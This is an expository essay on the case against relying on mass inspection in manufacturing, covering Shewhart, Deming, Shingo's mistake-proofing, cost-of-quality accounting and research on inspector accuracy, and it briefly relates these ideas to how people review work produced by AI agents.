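# The case against relying on mass inspection, and what it implies for reviewing the work of AI agents

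## What mass inspection is and who argued against it

Mass inspection means checking every finished item, or very many of them, to sort the good from the bad. Engineers also call it 100% inspection. Factories relied on it for much of the early twentieth century. Since the 1920s, statisticians and managers have argued that it is a poor way to get good products. The best known critic was W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993), an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan after the Second World War.

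In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Walter Shewhart (1931), a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described how the Bell System made a telephone. It had 201 parts, and the line and equipment that connected it to another telephone had about 110,000 more. Shewhart drew the production process as a funnel, with twenty or more raw materials going in at the wide end. Inspectors along the way removed bad parts before anyone built them into something more expensive, and a 100% inspection screen at the narrow end protected the customer.

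A manager at a telephone plant can test every telephone, test a few from each batch and judge the batch by those, or spend the money earlier in production, on better materials, tools and methods, until so few telephones are faulty that hardly any need testing. Plants usually combine these approaches. Shewhart did too, since he wanted a better process but still kept a final inspection.

### The terms of the choice

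A *defect* is a fault that would make the user of an item reject it or need it corrected. A telephone that does not ring has a defect, but a faint scratch under the base is probably not one. The *error rate*, written p, is the share of items that are defective before inspection. If a plant makes 10,000 telephones a month and 140 of them are defective, p is 1.4%.

Inspectors miss some defects. The *detection rate*, s, is the chance that an inspection finds a defect that is present. If s is 90%, inspectors who test all 10,000 telephones will find about 126 of the 140 defective ones. The other 14 are *escaped defects*, which pass all checks and reach the next stage or the customer. In general, inspecting N items lets N × p × (1 − s) defective ones through, compared with N × p if none are inspected.

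The *inspection cost*, k1, is the cost of inspecting one item. If a tester costs the plant $30 an hour and tests 20 telephones an hour, k1 is $1.50. The *escape cost*, k2, is the cost of letting one defective item through uninspected, perhaps $80 for a repairer's visit and a replacement. The ratio k1/k2 is the break-even error rate for a perfect inspection. Above that rate, checking everything is cheaper than checking nothing.

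Apart from the 1.4%, these numbers are invented. Shewhart reported that in a large trial under commercial conditions, the average share of defective product fell from 1.4% to 0.8% as engineers removed the causes of variation they could identify. On the imaginary line, that would cut the bad telephones from 140 to 80. But if the plant then dismissed its inspectors, all 80 would reach customers, compared with 14 before. To let only 14 through without inspection, it would have to bring p down to 0.14%. So a better process does not by itself make inspection pointless. That depends largely on how much better the process gets and on what an escaped defect costs.

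A process is in *statistical control* when its variation is stable, so that its past error rate predicts its future one, whether that rate is high or low. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, gave the example of 20 production workers who did essentially the same operation for a week. He plotted the fraction of defective items each worker made and found a single stable process, with 2% defective. Management could therefore expect about 2% the following week, and urging the workers to take more care would not change it.

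*Acceptance sampling* means judging a whole batch by inspecting a random part of it. Sometimes there is no alternative. Testing whether a fuse blows at the right current destroys it, so a maker who tested every fuse would have none left to sell. The maker might instead test 50 fuses from a batch of 5,000 and accept the batch if no more than one fails.

### From gauges to control charts

Sorting good parts from bad only makes sense once someone has defined what counts as good, and manufacturers took about a century to do that. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, traces the history from around 1787, when makers of interchangeable parts tried to produce them to exact dimensions. They found that they could not, and that they did not need to. By about 1840 they were using a "go" gauge, which passed any shaft that fitted into a ring of a given size. Because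 this gauge also passed shafts that were too thin, makers added a "no-go" gauge around 1870 to set the other limit. Workers then had some freedom between the two limits, and any part outside them was a defect.

Factories assigned checking to specialist inspectors, who compared items with a standard after processing, as NPTEL's *Introduction to Quality Management* describes. The plant scrapped defective items or reworked those with minor faults. Western Electric, which made AT&T's equipment, had an Inspection Engineering Department that later became the quality assurance department of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Corporate Learning and Quality Control at the Bell System, 1877–1929* (2005) explains that the Bell System had to vouch for the reliability of its equipment while still providing an economical service. Bell also made parts by the billion each year, so it had a strong reason to invest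 in inspection.

In 1924 Shewhart set out to interpret the inspection data from Western Electric's Hawthorne Works. He concluded that the records were of little use for predicting the future, according to *Introduction Historical Background*, the opening chapter of an online textbook on statistical quality control. His remedy was the control chart, which uses inspection to steer the process. Workers measure a small sample at intervals during the production run and plot the result against limits calculated from the ordinary variation of the process. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed, and the crew can stop and look for the cause before the run is finished.

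Shewhart thought a plant should reduce its defect rate only until a further step in control would cost as much as it saved in rejected parts, and he did not expect defects to vanish. His evidence that control lowers the defect rate was decent but limited. Besides the trial in which the rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%, he compared the stale bread returned to ten bakeries in one city over 36 weeks. The bakery with the lowest returns, at 1.99%, also kept best within its control limits. That fits his theory, but a well-run bakery might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to control charts.

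His colleague Harold F. Dodge instead studied how many items a plant has to inspect before it can trust a batch. By 1927 Dodge and Harry Romig had tables that gave the number. Under their plans, an inspector checks a sample and passes the batch if few enough of the sampled items are defective. Otherwise, inspectors check every item in the batch and remove the bad ones, so the plans still used mass inspection for batches that failed sampling.

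American industry was slow to adopt the new methods. By 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries used them in normal operation, and wider use came only with the war. In 1942 the Army Ordnance Department began to use sampling tables that Dodge and Romig had completed for it. If a supplier's quality fell below an agreed level, the scheme switched automatically to tighter inspection, and the supplier bore the cost of the batches the Army sent back. Deming and others taught wartime courses for people from the supplying firms. After 1945 most American firms could sell whatever they made, and the methods fell out of use.

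Japanese industry took up these ideas in the 1950s. Deming, in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan*, recalled teaching eight-day courses to 1,100 engineers between 1950 and 1952 and lecturing to the heads of large companies. He told the executives that their engineers' statistics would bring no great advance unless management took responsibility for its own part in quality. Joseph Juran, who had started his career in inspection at the Hawthorne Works, followed with lectures to Japanese managers in 1954. Deming reported spectacular results, including a steel company that saved 28% of the coal it burned per ton of steel. He was hardly a neutral witness, and he acknowledged that Japan already had some of the world's finest statisticians and a large pool of skilled workers. But by around 1980 Japanese cars had taken so much of the American market that American firms wanted to hear what he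 had taught there, and many went on to adopt the broader programme known as total quality management.

### Deming's third point

Deming set out his advice to those firms as 14 points for management in his book *Out of the Crisis* (1982). In the third, as quoted in Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, a guide to his ideas, he tells managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". He wants them to build quality in from the start, so that they no longer need mass inspection.

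Looser versions are common. Cherry, in *Quality (Part 11)*, a University of Waterloo course sheet, reprinted a newspaper article from the month of Deming's death that contains both the full text and a short form, "Cease dependence on mass inspection". The newspaper explained the short form as advice not to spend money on inspecting products as they come off the line. Deming's own sentence is narrower than that explanation because of the word "dependence".

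A plant depends on inspection when its output would be unacceptable without it. Deming joked about such plants, "you burn the toast, I'll scrape". A plant that has fixed its process may still inspect the output to learn whether the process still works. Hunter makes this distinction in *Inspection is too late*, a post for the Deming Institute. He calls inspection useful for noticing that a process has gone out of control and for judging whether an attempted improvement succeeded, but a path to failure when it is used to remove bad items before the customer sees them.

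Deming's other writings support this reading. He listed acceptance sampling among the proper uses of statistics, "where appropriate". In 1971 he called quality assurance between the stages of production vital, because a worker who receives defective parts will make a defective product however well he does his job. He also allowed exceptions to the third point. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, notes two: integrated circuits, because nobody knew how to make them without some being defective, and calculations and other paperwork in banks, where Deming thought mistakes were inevitable but intolerable. Baudin, who writes about manufacturing, adds that the car plants that adopted Deming's advice never stopped inspecting, but the main purpose of inspection shifted from filtering out bad units to controlling the process and learning about it.

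The best-known slogan against inspection, "You can not inspect quality into a product," is often credited to Deming too. Deming credited it to Dodge on page 29 of *Out of the Crisis*, in a passage that Hunter reproduces. The passage cites no article or lecture by Dodge, and the American Society for Quality's biography, *Harold F. Dodge*, does not mention the remark. The attribution to Dodge therefore rests on Deming's word. It is credible because Deming was well placed to hear the remark, having edited Shewhart's 1939 book, which Dodge had helped with for years.

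If Dodge did say it, he can hardly have meant that inspection is useless, because he spent his career designing inspection plans. DevelopSense's *You Can't Inspect Quality Into a Product* (2025), written by a software tester, objects to colleagues who nonetheless quote the line to dismiss testing. The tester points out that examining a patient does not improve her health either, yet nobody concludes that doctors should stop examining patients. The comparison is fair, but it does not refute Deming, who was criticizing firms that keep inspecting without fixing what causes the defects.

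### The charges, and why they matter again

Critics make three arguments against mass inspection. First, the firm pays to inspect every item, good or bad, and still has to scrap or repair the defective ones. Second, inspectors miss some defects, so even a firm that checks everything sends some bad items to its customers. Third, inspection makes producers feel less responsible for quality, because people who know that somebody else will check their work have less reason to get it right.

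The charges need different kinds of evidence. A firm can test the first against its own accounts, and the second by planting known defects and counting how many its inspectors catch. The third is the hardest to settle because it is a claim about how people behave.

People who use AI agents for office work now face the same question as the manager of the telephone plant. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing code or sending messages. A programmer can run several agents at once and get back more code in a day than she can read with care. Like the plant manager, she can check everything, check a sample, or put her effort into better instructions and automatic tests and then read little. Her choice is harder in one respect, because an agent's tasks vary much more than telephones of one model do. An agent may correct a spelling mistake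 in one task and change a payment system in the next, so an error rate or an escape cost that she has measured on one kind of work may be of little use for another.

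## Why sorting at the end of the line does not improve quality

If 5% of the items a plant makes are defective and it removes most of them, it ships a better batch than it made. But the next day 5% will be defective again, because removing bad items doesn't change what caused the defects.

### A missing nut

*A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, by Grout and Downs, reproduces an account of a General Motors machine that welded nuts into sheet metal panels. Workers further down the line attached other car parts to these nuts. The operator loaded a panel, and the machine fed the nuts in underneath, where he couldn't see them. If the feed jammed, the machine still completed its cycle and produced a panel with no nut. Sometimes nobody noticed the missing nut until the car was assembled and a worker tried to insert a bolt.

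By then the company had paid for all the work done on that car since the faulty weld, and the car sometimes needed a major repair. Fixing the fault at the welding machine would have taken only a nut. This defect clearly cost more when the company found it later, but whether that is true of defects in general is a separate question.

The delay also gives the machine time to repeat the fault. Suppose it welds one panel a minute and a panel takes four hours to reach the worker with the bolt. If the feed stays jammed, 240 more bad panels will be on the way when he finds the first. If the jam clears by itself after ten minutes, only about ten panels will be bad, but an engineer who checks the machine will find it working normally. The worker can tell her that a nut is missing, but not whether the feed jammed or the nut broke off later because the weld was weak.

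Operators who check each piece as they make it have a better chance of finding the cause of a defect, as Grout and Downs point out, because they may recognize what changed just before it occurred. A final inspector sees the piece hours later, often alongside pieces from other machines and shifts.

### The arithmetic of imperfect sorting

Final inspectors also let some defective items through, a share p(1 − s) of everything they check. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, that is 5% × 20%, or 1%. A plant could halve the figure by making half as many defective items or by raising the detection rate to 90%. For 10,000 items the numbers are:

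| | Defective items made | Found | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, s = 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| p = 2.5%, s = 80% | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| p = 5%, s = 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Customers get the same number of bad items either way, but the plant has 450 rejects to scrap or repair with better inspection and 200 with a better process.

Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% means that inspectors must miss half as many defects, and there is some evidence that this is hard. Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, tested nine trained inspectors at IBM who looked at computer chips through a microscope for visible flaws. The inspectors caught about 77% of the flawed chips at their normal pace of a few seconds per chip, and about 84% when they took three times as long. The researchers concluded that no setting of the variables they had studied would raise accuracy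 dramatically, and that any large gain would have to come from better training, procedures and equipment.

The formula also treats the detection rate as fixed, but it probably varies. According to *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*, many studies show that inspectors' errors change with the quality of incoming items, the type of fault and the complexity of the item. If inspectors find a smaller share of defects when defects are rare, halving the error rate will achieve a little less than the table suggests. The detection rate would have to fall a long way to cancel the gain, though, from 80% to 60% with p at 2.5%, before 100 bad items escaped again.

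*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes production systems where defects are so rare, about one in a million items, that human inspection is ineffective. Engineers there watch for signs that defects are becoming more likely, such as a shift in the average of a measurement, even before they find a bad item.

### Rejecting good items

Inspectors also reject some good items, a mistake called *false rejection* that p(1 − s) leaves out. The IBM inspectors rejected only about 2% of the good chips. On the line with 9,500 good items and 500 bad ones, a 2% rate would put 190 good items among the rejects, along with the 400 bad ones the inspectors found.

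The rate can be far higher. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, inspectors on the imaginary line would catch 425 bad items and throw out 3,325 good ones, so almost nine in ten rejects would be good. According to See, such a high scrap rate is unusual. Inspectors of weapon parts may well prefer to reject anything doubtful, but her result suggests that a plant risks scrapping many more good parts if it raises its detection rate simply by telling inspectors to be stricter.

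As a process improves, good items make up a larger share of what inspectors reject. If the error rate in a batch of 10,000 items falls from 5% to 2.5%, inspectors who detect 80% of bad items find 200 instead of 400. But if they still reject 2% of the good items, they reject 195 good ones. About half of the rejected items are then good, compared with a third before.

Inspectors make both kinds of mistake, so the number of rejects is an unreliable guide to how well a process is running. The trade publication PharmTech describes a drug manufacturer whose inspectors checked every finished vial for spots on the stopper. They normally rejected 2–5% of the vials. Over several weeks the figure climbed from 5% to more than 20%, although the inspectors and their surroundings had not changed, and the company's quality staff could find no clear reason. The increase could have come from worse stoppers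 or from a gradual change in what the inspectors counted as a spot, and no one could tell which from the reject count alone.

Deming (1972), in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions*, argued that whether an item is accepted or rejected too often depends more on how it was inspected than on how it was made. In his supporting calculation, several inspectors each check 51 randomly chosen items to estimate the share that is defective. If each inspector's results resemble each other slightly, with a correlation of 0.04, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 50 × 0.04 = 3 times what it would be without that resemblance. Deming considered a correlation as low as 0.04 an achievement in training inspectors that firms seldom managed.

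His remedy was to have every inspector test the same few items, perhaps one in a hundred, so that a supervisor could see who was drifting from the others. He and Morris Hansen used this method in a survey of buried gas pipes, in which four inspectors judged the pipe's condition at points across a large area. They found no sign that differences between the inspectors had mattered. This is good evidence that closely supervised inspectors can agree with each other, but they may still all be missing the same defects.

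### Why a second inspector helps less than expected

Managers unhappy with a plant's detection rate may decide to have everything inspected twice. If the first inspector misses 20% of defects and the second misses 20% of those, only 4% should get past both. On the line with 500 defective items, the number missed would fall from 100 to 20.

This calculation assumes that the second inspector is as likely to find a defect the first one missed as any other defect. Usually, though, some defects are harder to see than others. At IBM, inspectors missed about 6% of the chips with too little clearance at the edge, but 56% of the chips with the kinds of flaw that were hardest to see, such as two features touching where they should not.

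Suppose that 250 of the 500 defects are conspicuous and 250 are subtle, and that each inspector misses 4% of the conspicuous ones and 36% of the subtle ones. The first inspector misses 10 conspicuous defects and 90 subtle ones, so the overall miss rate is still 20%. Because most of the remaining defects are subtle, the second inspector misses about 33 of them instead of 20. If the first inspector's 100 misses were all invisible through that microscope, the second inspector would find none of them.

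Schoonard and colleagues considered double inspection and concluded that their inspectors agreed too often for the simple calculation to hold. All nine inspectors gave the same verdict on 79% of the chips, though that figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the chips were good and easy to agree about. The researchers also found that, for some kinds of flaw, most of the misses were on a few chips, so a second inspector would add little. For other kinds, the misses were spread over many chips, which leaves more for a second inspector to find.

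*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) concluded from a mathematical model of inspection that two inspectors are still better than one. But the paper also describes a "fault rate effect", in which detection gets worse with each further round because fewer faults remain to be found. Any tendency of inspectors to rely on each other would reduce detection further. A second inspector can also add to the false rejections. If either inspector can reject an item, and each independently rejects 2% of the good ones, the plant loses almost 4% of its good items. See tried a more selective method, using inspectors' confidence in their verdicts to guide further inspections, and found it neither effective nor efficient.

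A second check is likely to add more if it differs from the first. Schoonard and colleagues suggested having each inspector look for only some of the flaws, with the microscope set up to show those flaws well. A plant could also follow a visual inspection with an electrical test, which might reveal faults that no one can see.

### Shingo's three kinds of inspection

Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer at Toyota, classified inspections by what people do with the results. In *judgement inspection*, they separate good items from bad ones. In *informative inspection*, they send the results back to the people who run the process so they can change it. In *source inspection*, they check, before the work is done, that the conditions for doing it properly are in place.

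In the missing-nut example, an inspector at the end of the line who sets aside cars without the nut is doing judgement inspection. If the next worker after the welding machine checks every panel and tells the operator as soon as a nut is missing, that is informative inspection, and the operator can stop the machine after one or two bad panels. Source inspection means making sure the nut is in position before the machine welds.

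*Informative Inspection and Daily Work* (2017) reproduces Shingo's diagram of two routes to improvement. On the short route, someone catches an error, such as an empty nut feed, and corrects it before it causes a defect. On the long route, the defect occurs, and people then study it and act on its cause. Judgement inspection alone follows neither route, because it ends when the bad item is in the reject bin.

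General Motors engineers drilled a hole through the electrode that held the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire could touch only the nut. Current flowed through the wire only when a nut was in place, and without that current the machine could not complete its cycle. This is *mistake-proofing*, or *poka-yoke* in Japanese. Grout and Downs define a mistake-proofing device as any mechanism that prevents a mistake or makes it obvious at a glance. Shingo collected 112 examples in *Zero Quality Control*, and according to his publisher most of them cost less than $100.

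The wire checks every panel. So do the other methods Shingo recommended, in which workers check their own work or the work of the previous station. He accepted checking every item if each check took almost no effort and led to a change in the process. He criticized control charts because they rely on occasional samples, so some defects occur between one sample and the next.

Grout and Downs disagree with some of this. They conclude that Shingo's methods work less well than control charts when defects come from variation in a measurement, such as a diameter that slowly drifts. Shingo said that factories using statistical methods were too slow to correct their processes. Grout and Downs reply that a factory using his methods could also be too slow, because corrective action depends on the commitment of managers and workers.

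Mistake-proofing also probably cannot be used when nobody knows the correct answer in advance, according to Grout, as reported by the software vendor KaiNexus. An engineer can specify that there must be a nut under the panel, but she cannot build a mistake-proofing device for a medical diagnosis or a new engineering problem, where someone has to work out the right action.

### Why manufacturers still test engines

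Prevention has not eliminated final testing, even in the best factories. Baudin notes that the best car makers still test every engine before it goes on to assembly, and that people still inspect the paint on car bodies by eye. *Tests*, a US rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires manufacturers to run each aircraft engine, measure its fuel and oil consumption and its power, and keep it at its rated maximum continuous power for at least five hours. Only rocket engines are exempt, and for those the manufacturer must set up a sampling technique.

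A test run reveals things about an engine that no one could have checked while making its parts, such as its fuel consumption and power. Even if every part is within its limits, a few parts near the edge of those limits can combine to make an engine that burns too much oil. A run may also expose a fault that the designers did not anticipate and so built no device to prevent.

Prevention can fail too. A wire like the one in the welding machine could break or short-circuit, and it might not detect a nut with a damaged thread, because the nut would still conduct electricity. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, part of the company's handbook on quality control, therefore treats final inspection as a check on whether the process controls are working. The product should pass without trouble unless the controls have broken down, in which case inspectors must screen out the bad product as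 well as they can. The handbook calls this screening "emergency protection" and considers it almost never economical.

Some processes cannot yet make good items reliably, however carefully people run them. The handbook gives the example of a process that would normally make 2% of its items defective but has been making 12% because of carelessness. Sorting out the 2% may be necessary if customers cannot accept it, but the remedy for the other 10% is to run the process properly. The handbook regards this sorting as temporary, until engineers improve the process, but Baudin's example of lead shot suggests that it can last much longer. Makers pour molten lead through a sieve, roll the solid drops down chutes to separate the round ones, and recycle the rest.

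Baudin also thinks that Deming should have distinguished inspection by people from testing by machines, because properly calibrated test equipment gives consistent results. Deming had already written in a 1972 paper that replacing inspectors with automatic equipment does not remove the problem of getting valid results, and may not even reduce it. They are largely talking about different things. A machine can apply the same test to every item, but an engineer has to choose the test. If the test does not cover a fault, the machine will miss that fault in every item, and running the test again will not help.

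## Counting the cost of quality: prevention, appraisal and failure

A company that wants to know whether it spends too much on inspection must first find the relevant costs, which are spread across its accounts. Inspectors' wages are in one account, scrap is included in the cost of goods sold, and a repairer's visit to a customer may be recorded under travel. In the 1950s two American engineers gave managers a way to bring these costs together.

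Juran opened his *Quality Control Handbook* (1951) with a chapter on the economics of quality. *Quality Management Systems*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes how he divided the costs into unavoidable ones, such as prevention and inspection, and avoidable ones, such as scrap, rework, complaints and lost sales. He argued that by spending more on the first kind, a company could save a larger sum on the second, and he called such improvements "gold in the mine".

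Juran grouped the costs of prevention and inspection together, so his categories could not show whether a company should move money from one to the other. In 1956, Armand Feigenbaum of General Electric separated them by sorting quality costs into prevention, appraisal and failure. Companies now usually split failure in two, which gives four categories.

### The four accounts

*Prevention costs* are money spent to stop defects from occurring, such as on training, preventive maintenance, technical help for suppliers and process redesign. *Appraisal costs* are money spent to find out whether items are good, and include mass inspection, with its inspectors' wages, as well as test equipment and laboratory analysis.

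*Internal failure costs* come from defects that the company finds before delivery. It has to scrap, repair or retest the items, and sometimes stop the line. Feigenbaum used the term "hidden plant" for the workforce that only corrects mistakes, and estimated that it took up to 40% of capacity in many companies. *External failure costs* come from defects that reach customers. They include returns, recalls, warranty repairs, liability insurance, complaints and lost sales.

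In the missing-nut case, the wire that stopped the welding machine was a prevention cost. Paying someone to check for missing nuts at the end of the line would be an appraisal cost, and taking a finished car apart to add one would be an internal failure cost.

Accountants sometimes disagree about which category a cost belongs in. *Cost Management Through A Quality Management Systems*, a chapter of an accounting textbook, lists quality audits under appraisal, while a survey of German-speaking manufacturers, described below, counted them as prevention. Good items that an inspector wrongly rejects are harder to classify. The plant scraps or reworks them and records the cost as internal failure, although the inspection caused it. A plant with many false rejections will therefore understate the cost of its inspection.

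### One plant, before and after

The accounting textbook has an invented example of a plant that moves money from appraisal to prevention. The table shows the plant's costs at six error rates, with internal failures, external failures and lost sales combined.

| Error rate | Prevention | Appraisal | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $100 | $80 | $280 |
| 3.5% | $120 | $80 | $56 | $256 |
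| 2.25% | $140 | $65 | $36 | $241 |
| 1.25% | $160 | $55 | $20 | $235 |
| 0.5% | $180 | $50 | $8 | $238 |
| 0% | $200 | $45 | $0 | $245 |

Suppose the plant cuts its defect rate from 5% to 1.25%. It spends $60 more on prevention and $45 less on appraisal, a net increase of $15. Failure costs fall by $60, so the plant saves $45 overall.

In the example, external failures and lost sales stay at the same share of failure costs throughout, which would require the plant to catch the same share of defects after cutting its inspection budget almost in half. In practice the detection rate would probably fall, but there are far fewer defects to catch by then. At 1.25%, external failures and lost sales come to $7.50. Even if poorer inspection doubled that figure, the total would be $242.50, still well below $280.

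Companies may have to wait before they can cut appraisal. In the accounting textbook's other example, a company, Erecto, raises its prevention spending more than tenfold in a year. Its failure costs fall from $2.2 million to $800,000, but its appraisal spending also rises because the company wants to make sure the improvement is real. Savings on final inspection come perhaps two or three years later.

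Departments can also save money at each other's expense, which is a reason to add up costs for the whole plant. The same textbook tells of a line manager who found that his circuit-board equipment was out of specification and asked to stop for a day to repair it. The department manager refused. Two weeks later, piles of defective boards lined the aisles of the departments downstream. Her department had saved a day's output, but other departments paid for the rework.

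### The disputed curve

In the plant's table, the total cost is lowest at an error rate of 1.25%. Someone who looked only at these figures would stop there and accept one bad item in eighty. This is the older view of quality costs, close to Shewhart's idea that a plant should stop improving when the next step costs as much as it saves.

The reasoning is easier to see as a formula. Let V(p) be what a plant must spend on prevention and appraisal to hold its error rate at p, and let F be the failure cost for each percentage point of defective items. The total is

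C(p) = V(p) + F × p

A small reduction in p saves money as long as it adds less to V than it removes from failure costs. In the older model, V grows without limit as p approaches zero, because each remaining defect is harder to prevent than the one before. For example, if V is $40 divided by p, with p in percent, and F is $10, the total is lowest at p = 2%, where V and the failure cost are $20 each. In general, if V is a/p, the minimum is at p = √(a/F). A higher F moves the minimum closer to zero, but it never reaches zero.

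In *Quality Is Free* (1979), Philip Crosby, a former head of quality at the conglomerate ITT, rejected this idea of a tolerable level of defects. He wanted companies to aim for zero defects. Arthur Schneiderman, a quality specialist, argued in a 1986 article in *Quality Progress* that zero defects can be the cheapest level of quality if the cost of reaching it is finite.

The dispute is about how much it costs to prevent the last few defects. That cost must be finite for zero defects to be the cheapest level, but this is not enough. The plant in the table can reach zero for $245, but its total cost is lower at 1.25%. Going from 0.5% to zero costs an extra $15 and saves only $8 in failures. If engineers halved the cost of each of the last two steps, each would save more than it cost, and zero would be the cheapest level at $230.

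A plant has to find out what its next improvement would cost and how much it would save, and both numbers change, so neither side can settle the matter with a diagram. Supporters of zero defects argue that new technology and continuous improvement keep moving the lowest-cost level of defects, so a manager who settles at today's optimum will soon be making too many. *Cost Management Through A Quality Management Systems* reports that followers of Six Sigma, a quality programme developed largely at Motorola and General Electric, think there is a financially optimal level of defects. But Motorola's chairman, Robert Galvin, said the company's objective was perfection.

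*Quality Improvement and Learning in Productive Systems* (1986) models the moving minimum mathematically. In the model, a plant that makes better products also learns faster how to make them cheaply. If this learning lowers the cost of quality control, the best level of quality rises for as long as production continues. If it lowers the direct cost of manufacturing instead, the best level starts high and declines, but always stays above the best level for a plant without such learning. Whether learning leads to constant progress towards zero defects therefore depends on which costs it reduces.

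A defect rate that looks acceptable to the maker of a single part may be ruinous for a firm that assembles many parts into one product. If each of the 201 parts in Shewhart's telephone had an independent 1% chance of being defective, only about 13% of the telephones would be free of defective parts. At three defective parts per million, a rate the accounting textbook attributes to the computer maker Digital Equipment, more than 99.9% would be.

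### What companies' accounts show

The older curve implies that a plant can reduce its failure costs only by spending more on prevention and appraisal. Ittner (1996), in *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs*, compared this with the costs reported by 49 manufacturing units at 21 companies, using annual data for all the units together and quarterly data for individual plants. Most units kept reducing failure costs while holding prevention and appraisal spending steady or cutting it.

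That counts against a fixed trade-off and fits the idea that plants learn. It does not show that total quality cost is lowest at zero defects, because the cost curve can move down for years and still have its lowest point at a 1% defect rate. Some of the later gains may also have come from prevention that the plants had paid for before the records began.

Christopher Ittner then worked with Venky Nagar and Madhav Rajan on detailed records from twelve plants of one large company. Their *An Empirical Examination of Dynamic Quality-Based Learning Models* (2001) favoured models in which plants learn both from deliberate investment in quality and from making more of the product. The benefit also varied by type of prevention spending, so advice to spend more on prevention is too vague.

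The largest set of accounts comes from German, Austrian and Swiss factories that make machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment. In *Long-run quality performance dynamics and quality cost changes*, Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann used 204 pairs of observations, each comparing a plant's reported quality costs in one year with those three years earlier. In the later year, quality costs averaged 2.6% of sales, and slightly more was spent on prevention and appraisal than on failure. The total had fallen by 0.4 percentage points over the three years. Lower failure costs accounted for 0.34 points of that, while prevention costs hardly changed. Among the plants that reported defect rates for both years, the median plant cut its rate by about 40%.

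Plewa and colleagues also found that failure costs tended to fall together with prevention and appraisal costs. When a plant's failure costs fell by 1% of sales, its prevention and appraisal costs fell on average by 0.43% of sales. The researchers call this powerful evidence for Crosby's claim that quality is free, though they add that their results are only correlations.

The evidence is weaker than "powerful" suggests. All these costs are shares of sales, and the median plant's sales grew by about 30% between the two years. Any cost that grows more slowly than sales becomes a smaller share, so the shares can fall together even if neither causes the other. The paper's regressions imply that spending on prevention and appraisal, measured in euros, rose by around 40% on average. It is still a good result that the plants improved quality without spending a larger share of their sales on it.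 The plants had also volunteered for the survey, and managers who are proud of their factories may be more willing to do that.

Sturm, Kaiser and Hartmann (2019), in *Long-run dynamics between cost of quality and quality performance*, used what appears to be the same data and reported that quality costs grew less than half as fast as sales. Part of the saving may therefore come from size, since a plant that doubles its output does not need twice as many training courses or test benches.

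An earlier study, by Carr and Ponemon in 1994, partly supported the older model. According to Sisto's summary, prevention and appraisal spending had a significant effect on external failure costs but no significant association with internal ones. This is roughly what one would expect for appraisal, because a defect that an inspector finds becomes an internal failure instead of an external one.

In *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006) found that companies that track quality costs succeed in reducing them and improving quality. These companies most often use a scheme that divides the costs into prevention, appraisal and failure. Most quality programmes, however, do not track these costs. The published record is also probably too favourable, because companies whose efforts failed have little reason to publish a case study.

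Together, these studies make it unlikely that plants generally face a fixed trade-off in which fewer defects always mean higher spending on quality. They provide much less evidence about inspection itself. Appraisal costs fell relative to sales in the German-speaking plants, but only by a few hundredths of a percentage point at the median plant, and nobody compared plants that had cut inspection with similar plants that had kept it.

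### Does a defect cost ten times more at each stage?

Many advocates of prevention rely on a simpler argument, the "1-10-100 rule", which Tom Varian of the consulting firm Organizational Dynamics described to *Training* magazine in 1991. Under this rule, preventing a defect might cost $1, catching it by inspection $10, and letting it reach the customer $100. The accounting textbook reprints his remark without supporting data. Even if the figures are right, they are no argument against inspection as such, because a plant that cannot prevent a defect would still save $90 by catching it.

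Software engineers have a similar rule with a better documented history. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for its source in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) and found that nearly every citation led back to *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), a book by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Boehm had first reported the effect in 1976, when programmers still worked with punched cards. His chart combined data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Laboratories. The cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold between the earliest stage and delivery on large projects, but much less on small ones.

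Later writers mostly repeated these figures. Menzies and colleagues examined a table that claimed to list nine studies of the effect. Only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples. They found a few independent reports but could not get the underlying data, and the reports disagreed. Participants from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a defect after delivery cost more than a hundred times as much as fixing it early, while at a NASA centre, non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

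The researchers then ran their own test on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers calculated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a removal task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects it removed. The table gives the median time per defect in minutes.

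| Defect arose in | First review | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Integration testing checks whether separately written pieces work together, and acceptance testing involves the users. Later fixes usually took somewhat longer, but the time didn't increase anywhere near tenfold at each stage. The researchers could statistically distinguish a later stage from the earlier ones in only one case. Defects from the planning stage took 8 minutes to fix in the first review and 24 minutes in unit testing, where programmers test small pieces of code.

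The researchers found no large increase in the time needed for late fixes, although two features of the study should have made them look slow. The time for a late fix included running the tests, even when they found few defects. Defects that survive several reviews are also probably subtle, and would take longer to fix at any stage.

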